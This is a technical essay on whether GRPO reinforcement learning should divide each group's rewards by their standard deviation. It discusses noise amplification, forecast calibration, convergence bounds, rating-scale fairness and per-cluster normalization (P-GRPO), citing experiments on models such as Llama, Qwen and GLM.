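If rewards in one group differ only by noise, and rewards in another reflect a real difference twenty times as large, dividing by each group's standard deviation makes their advantages equal in size. If half of all groups were of each kind, the noise groups would supply 0.25% of the total squared advantage without the division and 50% with it.

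Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this argument in general form in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They write each reward as r_i = f_i + ε_i, where f_i is the response's true value and ε_i is noise with variance τ². The group's variance is then roughly Var(f) + τ². Dividing by its square root gives every group the same total variance, whether it came from f or from ε. On this account, the division is fine where differences in true value dominate, but harmful where rewards are noisy and tightly clustered.

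Researchers at Meta tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with eight responses per prompt and scores from a reward model. Removing only the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On the creative writing prompts of Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. The model's answers also became slightly more varied. On mathematics with 0/1 rewards and no noise, the division made little difference, as expected.

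That experiment trained each method only once and used GPT-4o to judge the responses. The confidence intervals for the two creative writing scores overlap slightly. When the researchers added a reward for diversity, removing the division improved the AlpacaEval score again but left the creative writing score about the same (69.7% with the division, 68.8% without). Still, of all the comparisons that change only the division, this one is the closest to training on user reactions, because its rewards are continuous predictions of what people like.

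Sparse 0/1 rewards can also make training unstable. *TRiMS* (2026), which trains models to reason in fewer tokens, attributes this instability to groups with very few successes and divides by the batch's standard deviation instead of the group's.

A good reply to the noise argument is that noise pushes in no particular direction if it has nothing to do with which response got it. In the group of four equally good responses, each was equally likely to get the 0.81. Over many such groups, each kind of response is reinforced and discouraged equally often, and the average update is zero. Magnifying the noise makes training less reliable, so a developer may need more data or a lower learning rate, but it doesn't teach the model anything false.

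That reply works for random errors, but reward models also make systematic ones. If a reward model scores longer answers 0.01 higher regardless of quality, then in every group where the real differences are tiny, the division turns that 0.01 into an advantage of ordinary size, always in favour of length. We can't tell from the Meta experiment how much of the improvement came from removing random noise and how much from giving less weight to systematic errors like this.

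### When one chance outcome scores the whole group

Random outcomes can push training in a consistent direction even when the randomness is unbiased. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed this for models that reason about a question and then report the probability that an uncertain event will happen. GRPO samples several forecasts for each question, but the event has only one outcome, which determines the rewards of the whole group.

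Their reward was the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. This is a *strictly proper scoring rule*, meaning a forecaster maximizes expected reward only by reporting the true probability. The Brier score, which uses squared error, is another. A model that maximized the average of either reward would be calibrated, so events it calls 70% likely would happen about 70% of the time.

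An example with the Brier score shows how the division spoils this. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and half the forecasts in a group are 0.7 while the other half are 0.9.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for forecasting 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for forecasting 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Centred reward of the 0.9 forecast | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
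| Advantage of the 0.9 forecast after division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

The 0.9 forecast is overconfident, and centring alone discourages it on average because its advantage is small and positive most of the time but occasionally large and negative. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the positive and negative advantages the same size, so the more frequent one determines the average, and training reinforces the overconfident forecast.

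The divisor here depends on the outcome as well as the context. It is 0.04 when the event happens and 0.16 when it doesn't, which makes the update for a single question point the wrong way. This result goes further than Liu and colleagues' objection, in which the division changed how much each question counts but left its update pointing the right way. More data doesn't help, because the error is in the average. Larger groups don't either, since Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern when they estimated the advantages with simulated groups of 1,000.

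The bias also reinforces itself. When the model's forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two standard deviations are about equal and the bias is negligible. As the forecasts gather above 0.5, the standard deviation becomes larger for the outcome that contradicts them, so dividing by it shrinks the penalty for being wrong. This pushes the forecasts higher, which widens the gap between the two standard deviations.

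Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on a synthetic task with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers. The model simply chose one of 99 probabilities for each category. GRPO training moved the model to the lowest available probability wherever the true rate was below 0.5 and to the highest wherever it was above.

In the second task, which used real experiments, Qwen3-4B had to predict whether suppressing a given gene with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. The model gave four forecasts per question. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen "no" case.

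| | Calibration error, synthetic | AUROC, synthetic | Calibration error, CRISPR | AUROC, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Removing the division fixed the calibration and brought GRPO level with PPO. Accuracy barely changed (0.75 for all three methods on the synthetic task, and 0.67 or 0.68 on CRISPR) because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would have missed the problem. Bereket and Leskovec measured the 0.292 at the training step that was best for the other methods, although GRPO's validation reward had started falling much earlier. The figure is therefore for GRPO late in training, and stopping earlier would have given a better one.

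Two other groups have found the same thing in forecasts of world events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on yes/no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, 7.9% were below 10% or above 90%. Extreme forecasts can be correct, so these shares don't measure calibration directly. But the version without the division sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish. After training on more questions with penalties for such text, this version had a calibration error of 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the original model and 0.043 for the market's prices.

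Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extended the theory to events with more than two possible outcomes. In the large-group limit, the division makes the model train as if outcome k had a probability proportional to

q(k) / (σ_k + ε)

where q(k) is its true probability given the evidence and σ_k is the spread of rewards that the group would have if k occurred. In the example above, leaving out ε, this gives 0.7/0.04 = 17.5 for the event happening and 0.3/0.16 = 1.875 for it not happening. The model is effectively being told that the event has a 90% chance. With more outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecasts or shift probability from one outcome to another, so overconfidence is not guaranteed.

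In their experiments, the division still led to overconfidence. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, with and without the division, under both the Brier and the logarithmic score. The division made the forecasts progressively worse by both measures, mostly by harming calibration, while the model's top choice was right about as often as before.

### What this means for users' reactions

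User outcomes are uncertain even when the response is fixed, because people rate inconsistently and may come back the next day for reasons unrelated to the conversation. Bereket and Leskovec mention human behaviour and preferences as a natural setting for training on uncertain outcomes.

The closest match is a model trained to predict reactions. For example, a developer might use GRPO to train a reward model that reasons about a conversation and then reports the probability that the user will return. The developer would score every prediction in a group against the same outcome, whether that user returned. I expect the division would push the model's predictions towards 0 and 1. If the developer then used them as rewards for a chatbot, they would exaggerate the differences between responses.

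Training the chatbot directly on reactions is different because each response gets its own reaction. If the rewards are 0 or 1 and each reaction is independent of the others given the response, the average update still points in the direction that raises the success rate, despite luck in the reactions. The division changes only the size of the update.

The division is less safe with star ratings. Suppose a plain reply always gets 4 stars, while a chatty one gets 5 stars 70% of the time and 1 star the other 30%. The chatty reply averages 3.8 stars, so the plain one is better. But as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, in a group of two the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The chatty reply wins 70% of its comparisons with the plain one, so GRPO reinforces it. If reactions are independent, this distortion fades as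 groups grow, because the measured standard deviation settles at a single value for the context.

That paper also gives some direct evidence that the division can change where training ends up, using rewards that depend on the other responses in the group. With a bonus for diverse answers and groups of four, training should in theory settle at 0.875 without the division and at 0.686 with it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division reached 0.695. The effect was much smaller on GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of survey questions, where results with the division were slightly worse than without it in groups of four and indistinguishable in groups of two.

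Simulated users could bring back the full problem at any group size. Suppose a simulator draws the user's mood once and rates every response in the group in that mood. In 70% of groups the user is relaxed and rates chatty replies half a star above plain ones. In the other 30% the user is in a hurry and rates them three stars lower. Chatty replies are rated 0.55 stars worse on average, but if each group is split evenly between the two styles, their average advantage after the division is +0.4. Drawing a separate mood for each response would avoid the shared outcome, but the mood noise would no longer cancel when GRPO subtracts the group mean.

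## The case for keeping the division

One defence of the division, from optimization theory, is that dividing by σ speeds up learning in contexts where the centre-only update is slow, and that the larger steps are safe under certain assumptions. Another is that people use rating scales differently. Without the division, users who spread their ratings widely have more influence than users who keep theirs close together, even if both care equally about good responses.

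### Slow learning where rewards rarely differ

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that a prompt's expected gradient is close to zero whenever the standard deviation of its rewards is small, under both PPO and plain reward maximization. This is harmless when the model already responds well, but the standard deviation is also small when the model almost always responds badly, so training can be slowest on the prompts that most need improvement. According to the paper, this can happen when training has to reverse a behaviour the model already has, or when a task's text differs from the pretraining data.

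A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. In this model, a single parameter sets the log odds of success in one context, and groups are very large. At the same learning rate, the centre-only rule needs 5.5 times as many updates as GRPO to raise the success rate from 1% to 50%. Part of this difference comes from GRPO's larger updates overall, since the division doubles the update even at a success rate of 50%. With its learning rate doubled to match, the centre-only rule still needs 2.7 times as many updates.

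### Larger steps where the objective is smoother

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Yin, Liang and Zhang, 2026) explains why larger steps in these contexts need not overshoot. A gradient gives the slope of the objective at the current parameters. How far a step can safely go depends on the curvature, which is how quickly that slope changes along the step. If the curvature never exceeds L, a standard step size is 1/L.

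Their proof assumes that each question has exactly one correct answer and that the policy is *log-linear*. This means that each possible response has a fixed list of features, and its log probability is a weighted sum of them plus a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. (A neural network learns its features, so this is a simplification.) If X is the size of the largest question's feature matrix, the curvature of a question's success rate obeys two limits:

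at the current parameters: curvature ≤ 4X²σ²

anywhere within a distance σ/X of them: curvature ≤ (5/2)X²σ

The curvature limit for the region around the current parameters covers everywhere that a GRPO step can reach. Its inverse is a step size proportional to 1/σ, which GRPO's division produces. The limit at the current parameters alone would suggest dividing by the variance, but it doesn't account for how the curvature can rise as the parameters move.

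Both are upper limits, and the true curvature can be much lower. In the one-parameter model above, the second derivative of the success rate is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is zero at p = 0.5, where the limit is highest. Ge and colleagues therefore tested only for a positive association between variance and curvature. As a stand-in for curvature, they used Fisher information (built from squared gradients of the log-likelihood), which takes less compute. The correlation was 0.41 when they measured both at the same checkpoint, but they found no significant correlation across different checkpoints.

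The proof then compares how quickly each method drives a question's gradient towards zero. The centre-only update uses a step size of 1/X², which is safe for the most sharply curved question. GRPO's effective step size is 0.4/(σX²), which is larger whenever σ is below 0.4, or in other words whenever the success rate is below 20% or above 80%. After T updates, GRPO's upper bound on the squared gradient is the centre-only bound multiplied, on average over questions, by

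C(T) = (5/2) × the average σ over all questions and updates

The division gives the better bound when C(T) is below 1, that is, when the average spread is below 0.4. This condition is easy to meet because σ never exceeds 0.5 and many questions are solved nearly always or almost never. But a better bound does not guarantee faster training. In the small-scale runs described below, the methods performed alike during the first 100 iterations, even though C(T) was already below 1.

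The proof's most important assumption is that different questions have orthogonal features, so an update on one question doesn't change the success rate on any other. Questions then never compete, and the weights affect only how quickly training reaches the optimum. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the main objection to the division, which was about questions that do compete.

The assumption seems to hold better early in training than late. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model before training, the internal representations of 1,000 pairs of questions had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.088, where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means parallel. The gradients of different questions also started out nearly orthogonal, but they became increasingly coupled during training and were no longer nearly orthogonal by the end.

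### Dividing without changing the objective

Ge and colleagues also propose IS-GRPO, a variant that doesn't need the orthogonality assumption. It uses importance sampling (IS), which draws some items more often than others and reweights them to compensate. IS-GRPO draws each question with probability proportional to σ and divides that question's gradient by 2σ. The factors of σ cancel, so the average update points along the gradient of the plain success rate. A question with a 5% success rate is drawn 44% as often as one the model solves half the time, but it gets 2.3 times the weight each time it is drawn.

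IS-GRPO keeps the step sizes that the curvature argument recommends and avoids the change of objective that Liu and colleagues criticize. Its convergence guarantee is also somewhat better than that of the centre-only update. Both methods converge at a rate of 1/√T, but the leading term of the bound for IS-GRPO is (4/5)C(T) times as large. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, C(T) fell below 1 early and ended at 0.47, which makes that factor 0.38. Part of the fall reflects progress on the training set, because solved questions stay in the average with a standard deviation of zero.

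In practice the cancellation is only approximate, because the trainer has to estimate the true spreads. Ge and colleagues keep a running estimate for each question. It starts at 0.5, and each new group of eight responses contributes a tenth of the updated value. If a question's success rate is 5%, a group of eight usually contains no successes, so the measured spread averages 0.117, well below the true 0.218. For an evenly split question it averages 0.464. Once the estimates settle, the 5% question comes up a quarter as often as the even one. Dividing by the group's spread raises its relative weight by a factor of 1.33, so its total contribution is about a third of what the plain success rate would give it. With small groups, then, IS-GRPO shifts training away from rarely solved questions, whereas the division alone shifts it toward them.

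### When the division helped and when it didn't

In the small-scale experiments, Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, which they split into 4,695 easy and 1,909 hard questions. They compared per-group division, batch scaling (one standard deviation for the whole batch) and the centre-only update, using groups of eight and three random seeds. The table gives accuracy in percent, with approximate values at iteration 300.

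| | Easy, iteration 300 | Easy, final | Hard, iteration 300 | Hard, final | MATH Level 2, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-group division | 95 | 97.2 | 85 | 87.1 | 58.3 |
| Batch scaling | 93 | 96.1 | 80 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
| Centre-only | 92 | 95.1 | 78 | 84.2 | 54.1 |

For the first 100 iterations, the methods were indistinguishable. Many groups produced no update, and the questions that did produce updates had similar success rates, so dividing by each group's own standard deviation was close to dividing by a constant. Between iterations 100 and 300, success rates spread out and the weights began to differ. Per-group division pulled ahead of the centre-only update by about 3 points on the easy questions and 7 on the hard ones. By iteration 500, its lead had shrunk to 2.1 points on the easy questions and 2.9 on the hard ones. Gradients had become more coupled by then, and the easy questions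 also had little accuracy left to gain.

Faster overall learning does not obviously explain the lead. All three methods used the learning rate that was best for the centre-only update, and Ge and colleagues report qualitatively similar results when each method used its own best rate. Their optimizer, AdamW, also largely cancels any constant rescaling of the gradient, but it does not fully cancel a factor that changes during training. The batch scaling results suggest that this matters. Batch scaling can't reweight questions within a batch, yet it achieved 38% to 48% of the final gain over the centre-only update. That leaves roughly half of the gain, or a little more, for the reweighting.

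The advantage disappeared at 7 billion parameters in the best-replicated run. Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 256 MATH questions of all difficulty levels and measured accuracy on those same questions. At the last checkpoint, the three methods were within one standard deviation of each other across three seeds. Averaged over the last three evaluations, accuracy was 85.9% with per-group division and 86.1% without any division. The model could already solve 68% of the questions at the start, so few questions produced updates, and those few had similar success rates. The 1.5-fold limit on reweighting in groups of eight can't explain why the smaller model's results differed, because the same limit applied to that model.

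IS-GRPO did better in that run, at 87.1%, probably because it stops drawing questions that the model has solved. The experiment had no version that chose questions in the same way but left out the division, so the result is little evidence about the division's effect.

Another 7B run trained on harder MATH questions and tested the model on AMC problems it had not trained on. Per-group division finished about 6 points ahead of the centre-only update and 2 ahead of batch scaling, but each method had only one seed and the test set was small. Ge and colleagues support the result by noting that the ordering persisted over the last 150 iterations. However, successive checkpoints of one run are not independent, and a lucky run can stay ahead for a long time. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the advantage was only slight. The runs that limit the claim were added after an earlier version of the paper,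 which reported only synthetic tasks and GSM8K.

A little evidence also comes from rewards based on people's answers. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, per-group division improved a 2-billion-parameter recommendation model, both with 0/1 rewards and with rewards averaged over responders. However, the final method uses the 0/1 rewards because they limit how much the division can magnify one person's answer.

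### Users with wide and narrow scales

The argument from rating scales applies to graded outcomes such as star ratings. It adds a second user trait to the additive model:

R = a_u + b_u · q(x, y)

As before, a_u is how generous the user is. The new term, b_u, is positive and is how much the user's rating rises when quality rises by one unit. Take four responses with qualities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One user rates them from 4 to 6 (a_u = 4, b_u = 2), and another rates them from 1 to 10 (a_u = 1, b_u = 9).

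| | Rates from 4 to 6 | Rates from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 4, 4.67, 5.33, 6 | 1, 4, 7, 10 |
| Centred rewards | −1, −0.33, +0.33, +1 | −4.5, −1.5, +1.5, +4.5 |
| Spread σ | 0.75 | 3.35 |
| Advantages after division | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |

Subtracting the group's mean removes the shift a_u, and dividing by its standard deviation removes the scale b_u. The advantages therefore stay the same under any shift and any positive rescaling of a group's rewards. *SetGRPO* (2026) uses this property as a check on its own training method.

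Without the division, the user with the wide scale has 4.5 times as much influence as a user with a narrow scale. This matters most when users want different things and the model can't tell them apart. Suppose the wide-scale user prefers long answers and four narrow-scale users have exactly the opposite preferences. The centre-only update still favours long answers, but with the division the update favours short ones.

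Researchers who collect ratings often make a similar correction. For *QoNext* (2025), more than 70 people rated model outputs from 1 to 5, and the researchers subtracted each rater's mean and divided by that rater's standard deviation "to eliminate individual scaling bias". *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) notes that this controls for the range of scores each rater uses and makes sense if the evaluator trusts all raters equally. These corrections pool a rater's scores across many items, whereas GRPO computes a new standard deviation for every prompt.

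The correction is only useful if the rewards still reflect each user's own rating scale. A reward model that predicts one average rating for everyone has already combined the scales, giving more influence to users who rate over a wide range, and dividing afterwards doesn't undo this. Outcomes of 0 or 1 have no personal scale to correct. If a user returns the next day 95% of the time, the spread is small because the outcome rarely changes, not because the user uses a narrow range of ratings.

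Developers can also remove the reward scale before GRPO computes advantages. *Pref-GRPO* compares the images in a group in pairs and uses each image's win rate as its reward, so only the order matters. If the comparisons give a consistent ranking without ties, the win rates in a group of four are always 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Every group then has the same standard deviation, so dividing by it doesn't change the relative weight of any context. The drawback is that a narrow win counts as much as a large one, even within a group.

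### Variance normalization as equal say

Philosophers and economists have studied the same problem when comparing people's utilities. A utility function represents how strongly a person prefers some options to others, but its unit is arbitrary, since doubling every number describes the same preferences. Adding up several people's utilities therefore requires a common scale. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, tentatively recommend rescaling everyone's utilities to have the same variance. They develop the argument mainly for moral theories that a person is uncertain between, but they think it applies to people too.

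Their criterion is *equal say*, meaning the choice of scale should not give anyone more influence over the decision than anyone else. Giving everyone the same utility for their best option and the same utility for their worst can still leave influence unequal, because it ignores how the ratings in between are spread. Suppose one user rates half of all responses 1 and the other half 10, while another rates nearly all of them 5, with an occasional 1 or 10. Both have the same range, but the first user has far more influence on typical choices. Equalizing the variance shrinks the first user's ratings relative to the second's.

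Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord define equal say geometrically. With n options, a utility function is a point in n-dimensional space. A function that gives every option the same utility has no influence, and any other function's say is its distance from the nearest such function. Straight-line distance makes this proportional to the standard deviation. GRPO meets this standard exactly within a group, since the squared advantages add up to G in every group whose rewards aren't all equal. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right measure, and other measures lead to other rules, such as equalizing the range.

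They also offer an argument from voting. Giving a utility function slightly more weight in a decision improves the expected result, as measured by that function. Equalizing this improvement across utility functions again leads to equal variances. If only the chance of changing the decision counts, and not how much the change matters, the argument leads to equalizing the average absolute difference between options instead. A collaborator on the project is less satisfied, writing in the post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that "in a certain sense, this work failed" and that no reasonable normalization is immune to lying. Under GRPO's division, a user gains nothing by stretching all ratings equally, but rating a favourite 10 and the other three responses 1 would raise the favourite's advantage in the example above from 1.34 to 1.73.

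Even if variance is the right measure, the result depends on which options it is computed over. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish *narrow* normalization, which rescales utilities separately for each decision, from *broad* normalization, which uses one scale across all the decisions someone might face. They reject narrow normalization, mainly because it makes every decision look equally important. GRPO's division is narrow. If a user rates two medical answers 1 and 10 and two greetings 7 and 8, the advantages are ±1 in both groups. The difference between the medical ratings is nine times as large, and broad normalization would preserve that ratio.

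Narrow normalization can also produce cyclic preferences. To adapt their example, suppose three kinds of user rate responses A, B and C, and the model can't tell which kind of user it is answering.

| Share of users | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 30% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 30% | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In a group of two responses, the division preserves which response each user prefers but not by how much. B beats A with 70% of users, C beats B with 70%, and A beats C with 60%. These preferences form a cycle, so the response that training favours depends on which pair the model samples. The average ratings are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C, so they form no cycle.

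GRPO also departs from the philosophers' proposal by measuring variance over whatever the current model writes. They want to measure it over a set of options with fixed probabilities, so that the scale doesn't shift from one decision to the next. Early in training, the wide-scale user above might give ratings of 1, 4, 7 and 10, with a context weight of 0.30. If the model improves until the ratings are 9, 9, 10 and 10, the weight rises to 2. The user's way of rating hasn't changed, but each point on the scale now counts almost seven times as much.

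Dividing by the standard deviation gives rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 about the same advantages as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), which gives this example, treats the result as a flaw because the first group reflects a much larger difference in quality. In its test run, training without the division was faster and reached a higher peak. But if the two sets of rewards came from a user with a wide scale and a user with a narrow one, treating them alike would be correct. *SAPD* (2026) leaves out the division to preserve the size of reward differences, but acknowledges that its argument does not show that a small spread means uncertainty or that the division is always harmful.

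### Adding noise to the scale model

Real ratings also contain noise. Let s_u be the standard deviation of the noise in user u's ratings, independent for each response, and let V be the variance of quality among the responses in the group. In a large group, the spread of the user's ratings is √(b_u²V + s_u²). A quality difference d between two responses therefore becomes an average difference in advantage of

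b_u d / √(b_u² V + s_u²) = d / √(V + (s_u/b_u)²)

Without noise, this equals d/√V for every user, as expected from the argument from scales. Noise makes it depend on s_u/b_u, the user's noise relative to their own scale, so users have equal influence only if this ratio is the same for all of them.

The next table sets d and V to 1 and compares four users.

| User | b_u | s_u | Spread σ | Effect of d, centre-only | Effect of d after division | Share of variance due to noise |
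|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide scale | 3 | 0.5 | 3.04 | 3 | 0.99 | 3% |
| Narrow scale, proportionally less noise | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 3% |
| Narrow scale, same noise as the wide-scale user | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 50% |
| Nearly indifferent | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 96% |

The division still makes users' influence more equal than centring alone does. The user with the wide scale has 30 times the influence of the nearly indifferent user before the division and 5 times afterwards. After the division, however, the nearly indifferent user's advantages are as large overall as anyone else's, and they are almost entirely noise. In large groups, independent noise slows training without biasing it, unlike the shared outcomes that made forecasts overconfident.

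Whether users should have equal influence depends on the developer's aim. A developer who believes that all users value the same qualities, and only wants to measure those qualities accurately, should give more weight to users whose ratings track them closely. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* tests a similar correction, which gives more weight to expert raters who mark more errors, on the theory that they are more thorough. A developer who sees ratings as something like votes has more reason to give users equal influence.

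Even then, b_u combines a user's rating habits with the strength of their preferences, which equal say treats differently. One user may rate from 4 to 6 out of caution, while caring a great deal about the answer. Another may use the same range because the answers seem about equally good. Correcting for the cautious user's habit is fair, but magnifying the indifferent user's ratings gives weight to a preference that is barely there. A developer cannot tell the two cases apart by looking at the spread. In the table, the careful narrow-scale user and the nearly indifferent user both have a spread of 0.51, so GRPO gives them the same context weight, although the careful user's ratings are 97% signal and the nearly indifferent user's are 96% noise.

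## The case for scaling by user group or by batch

Researchers need a user's ratings on many prompts to distinguish the user's rating habits from indifference between the answers in one group. Some therefore keep the division but compute the standard deviation over more than one group's rewards, such as all rewards from one type of user or all rewards in a training batch.

The user from the last section rated two medical answers 1 and 10 and two greetings 7 and 8. These four ratings have a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 3.35.

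| Response | Rating | Advantage with the group's mean and spread | With the group's mean and the user's spread | With the user's mean and spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse medical answer | 1 | −1 | −1.34 | −1.64 |
| Better medical answer | 10 | +1 | +1.34 | +1.04 |
| Worse greeting | 7 | −1 | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| Better greeting | 8 | +1 | +0.15 | +0.45 |

Dividing by the user's own standard deviation keeps the medical difference nine times as large as the greeting difference, as broad normalization requires. It also corrects for the rating scale, since a user who spread all four ratings twice as widely would have twice the standard deviation. However, if the user's mean is also subtracted, training reinforces the worse greeting, because its rating of 7 is above this user's average.

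### How P-GRPO works

Wang and colleagues, at Apple, subtract a long-run mean and divide by a long-run standard deviation, as in the last column, but they compute both for clusters of users instead of individuals. Their method, Personalized GRPO (P-GRPO), works as follows:

1. The developer sorts users into clusters, either by a known trait or with an algorithm such as K-means, which groups users whose data look alike.
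2. For each cluster p, the trainer keeps a running mean μ_p and a running standard deviation σ_p of all rewards so far. It updates both with each new reward, so it doesn't need to store old ones.
3. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt for one user, as in standard GRPO.
4. The trainer adds the new rewards to the cluster's statistics and computes each advantage as

Ã_i = (R_i − μ_p) / (σ_p + ε)

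The rest of GRPO stays the same. Because σ_p is unreliable when a cluster has few rewards, training starts with a warm-up period.

The running mean gives equal weight to every reward since the start of training, so it lags behind the current average reward when the model is improving. If a cluster's average reward climbs steadily from 0.4 to 0.8, the running mean ends at 0.6, and a response that is only average for the current model gets a positive advantage.

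### Does standard GRPO suppress some users?

Wang and colleagues argue that normalizing within a group favours common preferences over rare ones. In their example, a majority's rewards average 0.8 and a minority's average 0.3. With a shared mean, nearly every response to the minority would count as below average. But this happens only when a group pools responses to different users, and standard GRPO, as they define it, does not do that.

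Wang and colleagues also argue that GRPO suppresses clusters with extreme success rates. For 0/1 rewards, the average absolute advantage under GRPO is 2√(p(1 − p)) in the large-group limit, where p is the success rate. That gives 1.0 for a cluster with a 50% success rate and 0.6 for clusters at 10% or 90%. They write that P-GRPO corrects this imbalance. The Dr. GRPO complaint is the reverse because the two papers measure the weighting from different starting points.

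In the paper's example, P-GRPO produces the same advantages as GRPO if every prompt from a cluster has the same success rate ρ. In that case, μ_p = ρ and σ_p = √(ρ(1 − ρ)), which are also the mean and standard deviation of any large group from that cluster. The average absolute advantages are therefore still 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0.

With small groups, P-GRPO differs modestly from GRPO in the direction that Wang and colleagues claim. With groups of eight, the average coefficient on the contrast between successes and failures under GRPO is 45% as large in a 10% cluster as in a 50% cluster. Under P-GRPO it is 60% as large, because σ_p is computed from thousands of rewards and avoids the overestimated spreads of small groups.

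### What the cluster's mean and spread each do

Wang and colleagues also show how their advantage relates to GRPO's. If Â_i is the standard GRPO advantage, and μ_G and σ_G are the group's own mean and spread, then, leaving out ε,

Ã_i = (σ_G / σ_p) · Â_i + (μ_G − μ_p) / σ_p

Multiplying Â_i by σ_G undoes the per-group division, so the first term is the centred reward divided by σ_p. All contexts in a cluster have the same divisor at a given point in training, so they have the same relative weights as in the centre-only update.

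The second term is the same for every response in the group, so it only changes the baseline, though Wang and colleagues call it a bias correction. Changing the baseline does not change the direction of the average update. P-GRPO's average update for a context is ∇J(x)/σ_p, where J(x) is the expected reward. Without the second term, it would be (G − 1)/G times as large.

The second term does add noise. Suppose a cluster succeeds 70% of the time overall but only 10% of the time on one hard prompt. In 43% of groups of eight, every response to that prompt fails. Standard GRPO makes no update from such a group, while P-GRPO gives each response an advantage of −1.53. This shifts probability to responses the model didn't sample, which helps if some of those would succeed. If none would, the update is noise that cancels out only over many groups. On this prompt, subtracting the cluster's mean instead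 of the group's own makes the average update only one-seventh larger, but it makes the sum of squared advantages nearly six times as large on average.

Differences in generosity between users in the same cluster have a similar effect. A lenient user in a mostly strict cluster gives positive advantages to good and bad responses alike. The average update is still in the right direction, but the user's leniency adds noise that centring on the group's own mean would have avoided.

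P-GRPO corrects for differences in rating scale between clusters of users, but not within a cluster. If the user who rates from 1 to 10 and the user who rates from 4 to 6 are in separate clusters of similar raters, dividing by σ_p gives them equal influence. If they are in the same cluster, they share the same σ_p, and the first user keeps 4.5 times as much influence as the second.

Dividing by σ_p still gives more weight to clusters whose outcomes vary less. With 0/1 rewards, σ_p depends only on the cluster's overall success rate, so a cluster with a 95% success rate gets 2.3 times the weight of one with a 50% rate. Per-group division with groups of eight raises the relative weight of a context with a 95% success rate by a factor of only 1.33 on average. P-GRPO can therefore weight types of user more unequally than the method it replaces. But each cluster's weight is a single number, which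 a developer can inspect, cap or change.

With graded rewards, σ_p also depends on how much the mean reward varies between a cluster's prompts. Its square is the average variance within a prompt plus the variance of the prompts' mean rewards. Suppose two clusters of users both give ratings with a standard deviation of 0.5 on every prompt. In the first cluster, the average rating is the same for every prompt, so σ_p is 0.5. In the second, the averages vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.2, so σ_p is 1.3. P-GRPO gives the second cluster 38% of the first cluster's weight, although both sets of users separate good responses from bad ones equally sharply.

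The same formula limits how far P-GRPO can boost a neglected cluster. Wang and colleagues describe a case where σ_p is much smaller than σ_G, so P-GRPO enlarges the updates of minority or extreme clusters. This can happen for particular groups, but not across a whole cluster once the statistics are stable, because σ_p is then at least as large as the root-mean-square spread of the cluster's contexts.

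### The MovieLens results

The main experiment uses MovieLens-1M, a dataset of about a million film ratings from 6,040 users. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict which film a user would watch next, given the user's age group, gender, occupation and recent viewing. They used K-means to group users into ten clusters by demographic details, without considering how they rated films. The reward depends on correct predictions rather than user satisfaction.

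The gap in the table is the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served clusters. Per-cluster batch normalization, which the paper calls Stratified GRPO, computes each cluster's statistics from the current batch alone. Variational Preference Learning infers hidden variables that represent a user's preferences.

| Method | Accuracy | p-value against GRPO | Gap between clusters |
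|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.7190 | | 0.1247 |
| Per-cluster batch normalization | 0.7366 | 0.085 | 0.1120 |
| Variational Preference Learning | 0.7531 | 0.054 | 0.2320 |
| P-GRPO | 0.7566 | 0.009 | 0.1130 |

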